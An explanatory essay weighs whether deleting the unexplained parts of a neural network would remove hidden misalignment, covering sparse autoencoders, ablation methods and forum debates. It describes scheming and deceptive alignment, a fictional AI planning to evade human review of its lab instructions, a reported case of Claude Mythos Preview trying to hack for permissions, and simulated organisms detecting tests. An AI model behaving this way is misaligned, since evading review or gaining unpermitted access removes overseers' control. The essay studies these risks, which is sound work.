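# Would deleting the parts of an AI model that humans do not understand fix misalignment?

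## What it would mean to delete what we do not understand

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers. Developers set up a training process that adjusts these numbers until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. No person chooses the numbers or writes down how the trained network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by taking the network apart, guessing what the parts do and testing the guesses. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

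Nobody meets that standard for a large model. Researchers can explain only some of what happens inside one, and the rest is a natural place to look for misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims, or acting in ways, that its developers did not intend. One blunt proposal is therefore to delete the rest, so that no hidden aim can survive there. Judging that proposal requires knowing what a "part" of a network is and how removing one affects the others.

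### Weights, activations and features

A running network contains two sorts of numbers. The weights are fixed once training ends, while the network computes the activations layer by layer for each input. An artificial neuron multiplies the numbers coming in by its weights, adds up the results and outputs a number that depends on the sum. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a running list of activations, which researchers call the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so any component can influence any later one, as Li and Subramani explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

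Few neurons in a language model stand for just one thing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's overview of the field, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". No neuron in this scheme has a meaning of its own, so deleting neuron 1 would damage both "cat" and "chair" but leave "bread" intact.

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to something a person can name, such as French text. In the toy picture, "cat" is the direction that points equally along neurons 1 and 2. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network can store more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022)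 trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also reads as about 0.31 of each neighbour. The network still works because rare features seldom occur together and a later step can filter out weak false signals. But superposition makes deletion harder, because known and unknown features share the same neurons, and removing one direction also removes part of its neighbours.

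It is also unclear whether a feature has to be something a person can name. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features that way but were reluctant, because a network may detect something real that people do not yet recognise. In their example, AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might have found a chemical structure that helps it do so but that people do not understand at first. The deletion proposal would require removing the feature that represents this structure.

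A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that carry out one step or task. In one much-studied case, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to somebody. It fills in "John". To show that a set of components is the circuit for this task, researchers check that the model still gets the name right with everything else switched off, and that it fails with only those components switched off. The remainder is whatever the current explanation of a model does not cover, whether that is stray neurons, features that nobody can label or something with no name.

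### Splitting an activation into a known part and an error

One widely used tool puts a figure on the remainder. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It learns a dictionary of directions, many more than the activation has dimensions, and has to rebuild each activation out of only a few of them. For an activation x:

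x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b + e

The d's are the directions in the dictionary, which are the same for every input. The f's are the strengths of the features on this input, nearly all of them zero. The b is a constant offset, and e is the error, which is what the rest of the sum fails to capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write Sae(x) for the whole reconstruction, so e = x − Sae(x). Training reduces the error while keeping the number of active features low, and these aims conflict. An SAE that could activate thousands of features at once would leave less error, but a list of thousands of features is a poor explanation of one word. Li and Subramani used SAEs with about 16,000 directions per layer, roughly 100 of them active at a time. These SAEs left between 6 and 53 percent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

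The equation always holds because e is defined as the difference, so researchers who study circuits usually keep e. Li and Subramani, for instance, computed the error on the original input and held it fixed, so that the model with SAEs inserted gave exactly the same outputs as the model without them. Sharkey and colleagues object that the error term then holds "everything else", which fairly describes what the proposal would delete. The simplest form of deletion drops e and passes only Sae(x) to the next layer. A stricter form would also set to zero every feature that nobody can label.

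Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector e. This suggests that e contains structure the dictionary has missed, rather than only noise.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (4, 3), and researchers know one feature, whose direction lies along the first axis. The feature's strength is 4, so the reconstruction is (4, 0) and the error is (0, 3).

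A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second number from the first and fires if the result is above 2. Before the deletion, it computes 4 − 3 = 1 and does not fire. The deletion changes the 3 to 0, so the neuron then computes 4 − 0 = 4 and fires.

The deletion leaves the neuron and the strength of the known feature unchanged, and the researchers may even have labeled that feature correctly. But the neuron's response to the known feature depends on the second number, which they deleted. If that number represented a reason to refuse a request, the deletion has removed a check on the model's behavior. Deletion can also stop a neuron from firing. A neuron that adds the two numbers and fires above 5 would fire before the deletion, when the total is 7, but not afterward, when it is 4.

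### What goes in the empty place

Ablation is the general term for removing a component from a working network. The network cannot compute with missing numbers, so researchers have to replace the old ones, which they can do in several ways.

Extending the example shows the difference. Suppose the first number stays at 4 and the second is 1, 3 or 5, equally often, across the inputs the model receives. The intact neuron then fires only when the second number is 1, which is one input in three.

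| Kind of ablation | What replaces the second number | What the neuron does | How often it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | always fires | 2 in 3 |
| Mean | its average, 3 | never fires | 1 in 3 |
| Resample | its value on another input, picked at random | fires a third of the time, regardless of the input | 4 in 9 |
| Optimal | the constant that does least harm (here anything from 2 up) | never fires | 1 in 3 |

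Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. It deletes information that later parts of the model needed, and it may also "spoof" those parts by feeding them false information. In the table, losing the second number makes one answer in three wrong, and no constant replacement can do better. Zero ablation makes a further third wrong through spoofing, because the neuron has only ever received a 1, a 3 or a 5, and a 0 acts on it like an unusually strong signal to fire.

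In real models, spoofing can account for most of the damage that ablation causes. Li and Janson ablated attention heads (components that move information between words) and blocks of neurons in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zero ablation. Li and Subramani point out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component.

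How serious this problem is for an ablation study depends on what the study claims. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of replacement may change which circuit researchers find for the same model and task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example, again from GPT-2 small, in which components were ablated one at a time and ranked to identify backups, which take over when others fail. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, where guessing gives 0.5. On the other hand, Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with means in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions. For whole heads and blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. So a comparison between components may well survive a change of method, but a figure for how much ability a model loses through deletion is hard to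 interpret without knowing what replaced the deleted parts.

Resampling is the strictest test of a claim that some part of a model is irrelevant. If the part does not matter, the model should work just as well when that part takes its value from any other input. In an appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report that they found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation. They settled for mean ablation, arguing that it is more likely to understate than to overstate how well an explanation does.

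Mean ablation and optimal constants spare a model's abilities, but they can also spare some of what the deletion proposal is meant to remove. Mean ablation removes what varies from one input to the next and keeps the average. If the second number had been 3 on every input, mean ablation would have changed nothing, and an optimal constant would have reproduced the neuron's behaviour just as well. Both methods therefore keep anything in the part of the model that nobody understands if it is always on at the same strength. Zero ablation does remove it, but causes more spoofing.

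### Three versions of the proposal

The most literal version keeps the model and removes the parts we do not understand. With SAEs, this means passing on only the reconstruction, at one layer or at all of them. The result is a replacement model, a copy of the original in which more interpretable components replace some of the original ones. With circuits, it means ablating everything outside the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a common way to score the result. The method averages a measure m, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer, in three conditions: the whole model, the circuit with all other components set to their means, and the model with every component set to its mean.

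faithfulness = (m of circuit − m with all ablated) ÷ (m of whole model − m with all ablated)

If the whole model scores 10, the circuit 8 and the fully ablated model 2, faithfulness is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A second score, completeness, is calculated the same way for what remains when the circuit itself is ablated. Its ideal value is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. The name "faithfulness" overstates what the first score shows. A score of 1 means that the circuit gives the same result as the model on the chosen measure. A fully faithful explanation must also describe what the original model computes, and the score can't establish that, because two quite different computations can give the same output.

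A more ambitious version writes the understood part out as a new program and discards the network. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect. They can now write that method as ordinary code, without carrying over any unexplained weights. Whoever rewrites the neuron in the example above can also change its threshold, which isn't possible when the remainder is dropped in place. But no threshold recovers the second number, and even the best possible rewrite would be wrong on one input in three. Rewriting also requires more understanding than an SAE provides. An SAE lists the features present in an activation but, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, it does not describe the mechanism that turned one layer's features into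 the next layer's.

Another option is to train a model so that the remainder is small from the start, and then prune it. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale. They forced most of a model's weights to zero during training. Then, for each of a set of simple Python tasks, they cut the model down to the few nodes the task required and froze the deleted nodes at their mean activation. This approach requires training a new model, while dropping the remainder and rewriting both start from an existing one.

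### Deleting a part that is known to be harmful

The more familiar way to edit a model is to find a feature that seems to drive bad behaviour and block it, leaving everything else in place, including the parts researchers do not understand. In computer security terms, this is a blocklist. Deleting everything researchers do not understand is an allowlist, which keeps only what has passed inspection. An allowlist removes the unlabelled harmful features that a blocklist misses, but it also removes unlabelled useful ones, including safeguards.

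A feature whose label sounds dangerous can turn out to be restraining the model. Astral Codex Ten retells an episode from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. An SAE showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts, but when Anthropic tried blocking them, the model became more aggressive. According to the blogger, the features had been contributing to thoughts that an action was risky and therefore off limits. This is one case, told second-hand, but it resembles the (4, 3) example. The researchers had a reasonable idea of what the features responded to but were wrong about how the rest of the model used them.

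### The kind of misalignment at stake

Much misalignment is easy to see, as when a model flatters its users, but the deletion proposal targets a kind that is harder to see. The vocabulary for this kind comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. The network that training produces may sometimes be an optimiser too, and Hubinger and colleagues then call it a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they use for "below", as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network, not to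 a smaller agent inside it that could be cut out.

A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, developers might reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek either doors or red things, and in those mazes nobody could tell which. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently pursue the wrong target.

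In that case the mismatch is an accident, and a test with blue doors exposes it. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a mismatch that the model would hide. A robot moves on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Only the first two rounds are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training will change its objective to reaching A. The robot therefore reaches B only once if it goes there in the first round, but three times if it goes to A in both training rounds and to B in the rest. Hubinger and colleagues named this deceptive alignment. It is now more often called scheming, which means behaving well under training or observation in order to pursue other aims later.

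"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment: the model's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights, the model must have some picture of what training is selecting for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. All this was hypothetical in 2019, and the paper distinguished whether the conditions could hold from whether they were likely to. If they do hold, a deceptive robot has the same training record as a robot that wants to reach A, and more training rounds of the same kind would not separate the two. They differ in the computation that leads to each move, which is in the weights and activations.

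## The case for deleting the unexplained parts

An early form of the proposal appeared in March 2020, in an online discussion of *Zoom In*, an article about image classifiers from Chris Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights join them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. For example, an image classifier typically recognises dogs by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the results. The team wanted researchers to test such claims the way biologists test claims about an organism. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

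Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", summarised *Zoom In* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. One commenter there worried that researchers would become skilled at "telling stories" about 95 percent of a network's weights, while the other 5 percent might still hide something important, such as a mesa-optimiser or deception.

A commenter pointed out that the article was a scientific project and did not set out to tackle mesa-optimisers, but suggested that people who understood the algorithms in 95 percent of a network could use the work to write those algorithms out again independently, as a completely transparent program. The commenter then asked how much performance this program would lose without the other 5 percent. A large loss would be bad for both safety and the science, because it would suggest that the circuits approach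 had not explained much of what the network does.

Another commenter hoped to shrink the unexplained part before deleting it. Once researchers know what causes circuits to form, they could add a training penalty that favours interpretable ones, and so raise the explained share from 95 to 99.9 percent. One could then believe that pruning the rest "isn't a big deal".

Even if only 0.1 percent of a model with 100 billion weights were unexplained, that part would have 100 million weights, roughly as many as GPT-2 small. It could in principle contain a whole language model, so someone worried about hidden aims would still have a reason to delete it.

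### The argument in steps

Nobody in the thread spelled out the full argument for deletion, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A model needs machinery to pursue an aim of its own. Something in its weights and activations has to represent the aim and choose actions that serve it. If the model is deceptive, something also has to keep track of whether training is still going on.
2. Every piece of that machinery is either in the part of the model that researchers understand or in the remainder.
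3. Researchers would recognise any piece in the understood part, and could then remove it or abandon the model.
4. Deleting the remainder destroys any piece that is there.
5. So no such machinery survives without somebody knowing about it.

The argument's first step is hard to dispute, because even a deceptive robot that showed no bad behavior in training has to compute its actions somewhere in its network.

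Deletion also does not have to remove the whole mechanism. Suppose scheming requires ten components, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being in the understood part. The chance that all ten are there is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. In those cases, humans understand every component and step 3 applies. In the other 40 percent, deletion removes at least one component, which breaks the mechanism.

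Unfortunately, the same calculation applies to any useful ability that depends on ten components, so deletion would break 40 percent of those abilities as well. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of the model, deletion would break about 1 percent of the schemes and about 1 percent of the useful abilities. Understanding more of the model therefore reduces the damage to useful abilities, but it also leaves more dangerous mechanisms for people to recognise in step 3.

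### The four premises

Step 4 is worth taking only if the model still works without the remainder. A network that no longer works is safe, but developers would keep using the original, so the deletion would protect nobody. The question of how well the model would perform came up in the first reply, and nobody in the thread offered a number.

Step 3 assumes that the explanations are right. If researchers have mislabelled part of a deceptive mechanism as a grammar feature, they won't delete it. The reader who started the exchange spoke of "telling stories", which suggests a worry about the explained 95 percent as well as the unexplained 5 percent. Olah shares some of that worry. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he called networks "very easy to misunderstand" and gave this as a reason for starting with pieces small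 enough to check objectively.

Step 3 also assumes that understanding every part amounts to understanding the whole. Olah and colleagues hoped it would, and thought that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. One commenter in the *Zoom In* thread tested this hope on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. It is easy to predict what one square will do next, but there is no obvious way to predict whether it will be on after a million steps without simulating them all. Since the players already know every rule, deleting the unexplained parts would remove nothing and make the game no easier to predict.

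One commenter replied that a trained network is different because the physical world is full of structures that repeat and behave predictably, such as trees and cars, and a network trained on data about the world will probably reflect them. The same commenter contrasted this with SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose computations look basically random. Another added that even the Game of Life contains a "large bestiary" of stable patterns, and that the Hashlife algorithm runs it much faster by exploiting its repetitions. These replies give some reason to expect order at the large scale, but they do not establish that people who have labelled all the small parts will notice it.

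The last premise, which nobody brought up in 2020, is that the deletion lasts. Steps 1 to 5 describe a model just after the deletion, but developers often keep training a model. The conclusion no longer holds if later training rebuilds the deleted mechanism or the surviving components take over its function.

The commenter who proposed re-implementing the 95 percent made a much weaker claim than step 5. They wrote that the new program would not "eliminate all safety concerns" and would only address the worry about what might be hidden in the unexplained 5 percent. A fully readable program can still do harm if its readers miss the harmful lines or its owners want it to do harm.

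### No need to find the danger first

The main attraction of deleting the unexplained parts is that it removes whatever dangers they contain, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Testers, by contrast, usually have to know what they are looking for. To discover that an agent seeks red things and not doors, they have to think of building a maze with blue doors. To discover a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, they have to hit on the trigger or find some trace of it inside the model.

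Someone applying the deletion rule only has to know which parts of a model they can vouch for, whereas an auditor has to recognise the fault. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account by another writer who discussed it with Olah at length, describes an "auditing game" that the OpenAI team used to measure its progress. One researcher tampers with a network, perhaps so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out what was changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. The auditor can stop after finding the fault, but someone applying the deletion rule has to explain everything they want to keep.

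The rule also moves the burden of proof, because a part must be explained to be kept. In the same account, Olah compares networks to bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not see a reason to worry about a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, a bridge without such an analysis looks alarming. Olah hoped that partial understanding of networks would similarly make the unexplained amount "glaring and concerning", and the deletion proposal turns that concern into a requirement.

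Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes many of the risks of generative AI to the opacity of the models, and thinks these risks would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said complete success would mean that people understood "absolutely everything" inside a very powerful system and could be confident that nothing unsafe was going on. He also hoped, more modestly, that researchers might understand one slice of a model, enough to tell whether it is being manipulative at that moment. Failing that, they might catch problems some of the time and get a chance to start again.

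Enumerative safety is an ambitious plan to list all of a model's features and show from the list that the dangerous ones are absent. A list that covers 95 percent of a model can't show this, because a dangerous feature could be in the other 5 percent. Researchers can try to extend the list until it covers the whole model, or they can delete the parts of the model that the list doesn't cover. Deletion makes the list complete without any further discoveries, which is probably the best thing about the proposal.

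Researchers would still have to interpret a complete inventory. A model that can follow a detective novel presumably represents lying, so finding a feature for lying would not prove that the model lies. Researchers would also have to check which circuits use the feature and for what purpose.

### Weights written by hand

All of this depends on people understanding a network well enough to vouch for it. In 2020 and 2021, the best evidence that they could came from vision models. Olah told 80,000 Hours that his team had understood chunks of networks "so well that we can go and hand-write weights". He considered this a very high standard. Researchers can call a neuron a curve detector once they see what makes it fire, but to write its weights they need to know which earlier neurons feed into it, how strongly, and whether each one pushes it towards or away from firing.

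In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, that respond to curves at particular orientations. They traced how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges. Then they built a small network from scratch, setting its weights by hand based on what they had learned. The handmade neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did to artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations.

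For one small piece of a network, people did roughly what the first reply in the 2020 thread had imagined, reading an algorithm off the weights and rebuilding it from its core ideas. But the copy is only approximate, and its difference from the original is still an unexplained remainder. That remainder could be noise or something that later layers of InceptionV1 rely on, and comparing how the two respond to drawn curves can't show which. Curves are also easy for a person to recognise. Researchers who took apart a scheming model would have no equivalent of a drawn curve to test each neuron with.

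In 2021 Olah put the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood at about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Covering even 100 billion weights would take two million circuits of that size. Olah was still optimistic. Large models contain recurring patterns, and understanding a pattern once, as with the left-facing and right-facing dogs, can sometimes make the job ten times smaller. People might also put enormous amounts of labour into auditing a network if the stakes were high enough. And if the same circuits form in different models, as his team had claimed, some of the work would carry over from one model to the next.

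*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares the end product to decompiled software, which is readable code recovered from a finished program. Olah expected the code to be faithful to the network and intelligible to people, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He thought anyone willing to put in the effort could achieve this, if necessary by inspecting every neuron.

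One commenter in the 2020 discussion, who had not yet read the article, doubted this picture of networks because very deep residual networks succeed even though each layer makes only a modest addition to what it receives. Such a network seemed to be doing a continuous "massaging" of the data, unlike a decision tree that a person could follow. If that is right, there may be no clear boundary between an explained 95 percent of a network and an unexplained 5 percent, and a rule about deleting the unexplained part would be hard even to apply.

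Olah expected models to become harder to understand at some point. Slightly better image classifiers had turned out to have clearer concepts, with InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, and he guessed that this trend would continue until models reached about human-level performance. Beyond that, their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. If he is right, deletion would reduce performance least in models about as capable as people, and more and more in models that surpass them, because the concepts that make those models better than their makers would be among the first deleted.

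### Whether anything large would hide in the remainder

Another reply in the *Zoom In* thread questioned whether the original worry was realistic. The commenter thought it "quite unlikely" that ordinary training would by chance scramble computations as large and organised as optimisation and deception. If they did end up in the unexplained 5 percent, the commenter argued, something must have put them there on purpose. The commenter called this adversarial obfuscation and gave the example of gradient hacking, in which a model behaves during training in ways that influence how training changes it. The commenter offered this only as a hypothesis, and on that basis suggested using the 95 percent transparency during training to prevent the model from becoming deceptive, rather than deleting the unexplained parts.

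Another commenter disagreed about what happens by default, and pointed to a paper on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The paper argues that the alterations work because classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people do not perceive, even though nobody hid them. The commenter also imagined an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory as it reads a sequence, that had learned to act as a finite state machine. A turnstile is a simple finite state machine, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. The commenter thought the network's version might well be hard to unravel and still be a relevant part of the computation.

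The small transformer that learned modular addition fits this second view, since it had no motive to conceal its method, yet researchers were slow to recognise it. But they did eventually recognise it, and modular addition is much simpler than planning. The commenter who brought up adversarial examples accepted that size was the real issue and asked whether "really big stuff" could also become opaque by default, a question the thread did not settle.

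Deletion may do little for safety if only a scheming model would hide something as large as an optimiser. The unexplained parts of an ordinary model would then contain no optimiser, so deleting them would remove some of the model's abilities and make it only slightly safer. A scheming model would be hiding its optimiser deliberately, and if it can make that machinery unreadable, it may also be able to make it look innocent. Inspectors would then think they understood the machinery and would not delete it.

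If large, important computations often become opaque without anyone intending it, deletion has much more to offer, because a dangerous mechanism could easily be in the unexplained parts, hidden only by its complexity. But many of the model's useful abilities would be there for the same reason, and nobody could separate the two without first understanding them.

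## The case against: a dangerous whole can be made of understood parts

The main objection to the proposal is that a model could still be misaligned even if researchers explained most of it correctly, removed the rest, and kept it able to do its job. A dangerous plan may come from the way harmless parts work together, in which case removing the unexplained parts would leave the plan untouched.

### A huge program with readable variables

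In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues published *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the safety group Redwood Research, were sceptical, while Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful. Much of the debate is about how much of a model's performance explanations can account for, but in one passage they discuss whether interpretability could rule out scheming.

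Greenblatt considered a case where researchers have explained only some of a model's components. The scheming could be in the others, and deleting those would remove it. He also considered a case where researchers explain the whole model by turning it into a huge program. People can understand every variable in this program, changing a variable has roughly the effect they expect, and each piece makes sense on its own. Greenblatt thought that even this might not rule out "unforeseen interactions" that amount to scheming. Deleting the parts of a model that people don't understand would at best leave a program of this kind.

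A thought experiment in the comments, by the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, shows how familiar parts can produce something new. It describes a network that draws animals from fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. With the right numbers, the network will draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. Bushnaq was making a different point, about whether SAEs find the variables that a network really uses, but the example also shows that an inspector could approve all fifty numbers without ever thinking of a unicorn.

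Combinations of features are hard to check because there are so many. The 16,000 or so features in one of Li and Subramani's SAEs form about 128 million pairs and 683 billion groups of three. Most of these combinations probably do nothing interesting, but someone who has studied each feature separately hasn't checked any of them.

Greenblatt allowed one exception, a program with "a very nice and clean internal organization". Suppose the 16,000 features fell into 16 modules of 1,000, and each module passed only a single number to the others. An inspector could check the modules one at a time and then check how the 16 numbers interact. This would leave about 8 million pairs and 2.7 billion groups of three features to check within the modules, and the reduction would be even greater for larger groups. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that a real model would be this well organized.

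John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments that people should look for this sort of boundary, a small set of variables that carries everything one chunk of a network passes to the rest. Each boundary would rule out many interactions, even before anyone knew what happened inside the chunk. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already looks for sparse structure, but that explanations stop being sparse when researchers demand high accuracy. Shah guessed that this happens because the models are messy, so better methods wouldn't help, while Wentworth guessed that the methods are still primitive. If Wentworth is right, the exception might cover more models than Greenblatt expected.

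Greenblatt doubted that even successful interpretability would shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. If someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is a schemer, the odds are 1 to 4. A tenfold shift makes them 1 to 40, or about 2.4 percent, which is a big improvement but not a guarantee. Greenblatt gave no example of understandable parts that add up to scheming, and only mentioned in passing that other people had written about complex systems. The argument is that nobody can yet rule out such interactions, and it doesn't establish that they are common.

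Nanda's more general reply to the sceptics was that models have real structure that people can understand, and that an explanation can be useful without covering everything. Nanda also thought that much of the safety-relevant difference between a weaker and a stronger model comes from a few crucial places. If so, inspectors could concentrate on those. But Nanda was pessimistic about the complete inventory of features that enumerative safety calls for. The dialogue also contains a prediction that deception will turn out to consist of many small features that blend into a model's general understanding of social situations. Inspectors could hardly label such features safe or dangerous.

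A commenter on Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* made the deletion proposal in May 2025, suggesting that people who understood 99.9 percent of a model could "just run your understanding" and leave out whatever might be hiding in the other 0.1 percent. They could then use the result to do research or to oversee less trustworthy models. Shlegeris agreed in principle but pointed out that existing explanations fall far short of 99.9 percent. Another commenter replied that understanding that much of a model would mean understanding a very long list of rules of thumb, and did not know what might come from "combining many things that individually make sense". This commenter was more worried, though, about whether anyone could reach 99.9 percent, and thought the proposal would plausibly help if they did.

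### Deception without a deceptive part

In March 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Deep Deceptiveness*, a detailed story about harmless steps that combine into a harmful plan. The essay is for people who hope to simply train AI systems not to deceive, but its argument is also relevant to deletion.

In the story, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory where people carry them out. Training has given the AI internal detectors that shut down any thought leading towards deception. It has also given the AI useful habits, such as simplifying a plan and looking for flaws in the simple version. Through this habit, the AI notices that unusually long instructions have led to long delays in the past, and it estimates a more than 1 percent chance that its latest and longest set will occupy the lab for 200 years.

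The delays occur because human operators read long instructions before deciding whether to allow them. The AI can't think about how to avoid this review, because the detectors block the thought. But it can still investigate obstacles, and it finds that new kinds of instructions cause longer delays than familiar ones, and that the delays have something to do with the operators. This triggers the detectors, and the investigation stalls.

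A monitoring process tries to get the work moving again with another habit that has worked before, translating a problem into an abstract form and solving it there. The AI turns the situation into a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links. The operators become points, and their tendency to check things carefully becomes a weight. An ordinary search then finds a plan for slipping past human review, which is to send a dozen or so small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. The detectors miss the plan because they have never been applied to graphs, and applying them there might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

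Inspectors would understand simplifying, translating and searching, and would want to keep all three because the AI needs them for its ordinary work. Deletion would therefore leave the AI able to reach the plan by the same steps. Soares attributes the outcome to the fact that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's immediate goal. An AI that gets better at finding useful facts will tend to find this one too, even if developers have blocked the most direct way of thinking about it.

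Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely in its details, so it is evidence that such a thing could happen but little evidence of how often it would. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, read a draft and asked why the AI would use something as elaborate as a graph to get around its detectors, rather than something more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. Xu also thought that the AI in the story had failed to understand the consequences of its actions, and that most people who want honest AI plan to train it to report its internal workings faithfully. Soares answered that an AI may understand its workings perfectly well but not care about reporting them, and that making it care is the tricky part.

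Another reply is that the AI in the story has only reflexes against deception, while it pursues its experiments with all its intelligence. If it wanted to be honest as much as it wanted to run experiments, it would use the same skills to check whether its plans might mislead the operators, and would reject the one about the weekday. This seems right, but sceptics respond that honesty is harder to instil than a goal such as running experiments, because it covers a vast range of behaviour with no clear boundaries.

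The story is also a bigger problem for deletion than for interpretability in general. Someone reading the AI's activations while it worked would find a graph that includes the operators and a score for how carefully they check, which should raise the alarm. But the graph exists only while the AI is working on this problem. Researchers who pruned the AI's weights a month earlier would have found a general method for searching graphs, with no operators in it.

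Soares leaves open the possibility that the problem can be solved. Developers could try to build an AI for which deception is never useful, or make sure that it never combines its skills to deceive. The second option would take a deep understanding of how the AI recombines what it has learned. Soares imagines restricting the subjects it may think about and having a large staff review every clever new combination that suddenly raises its expected chance of success. This would require much more understanding than a list of labelled parts provides, and people would have to keep using that understanding after the AI starts work.

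Something similar has happened in a much simpler system. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a post that builds on the essay, recounts an experiment from 2000 by the computer scientist Charles Ofria. Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, the program paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop replicating there and resume once they left.

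The organisms did not know that Ofria existed. The post attributes the deception less to them than to their environment and the way Ofria supervised them. But the organisms needed some way to recognise the test, and a person who read their code might have found it. The case therefore supports the claim that deception requires no intention to deceive more strongly than the claim that there is no deceptive part to find. Ofria eventually solved the problem by watching for the unwanted behaviour itself and shutting it down when it began.

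### A search that people can read

A model with its own aim need not be hard to understand either. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser does not require its search or objective to be hard to read. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that a mesa-optimiser can have very low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it) and still behave in arbitrarily complex ways. A list of the right move for every situation grows with the number of situations, while a search procedure can stay the same length. The paper therefore predicts that training on varied tasks will favour compact search.

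The robot that wants to reach corner B could run on a program that lists all 32 ways to choose between A and B over five rounds, works out how many visits to B each would bring once training has had its effect, and picks the best, which is A, A, B, B, B. A programmer could write this in a few lines and make every line clear. A reader would probably notice the scheme too, because the program is so small and one of its lines counts visits to B. The scheme would be harder to notice in a program where no single line states the aim.

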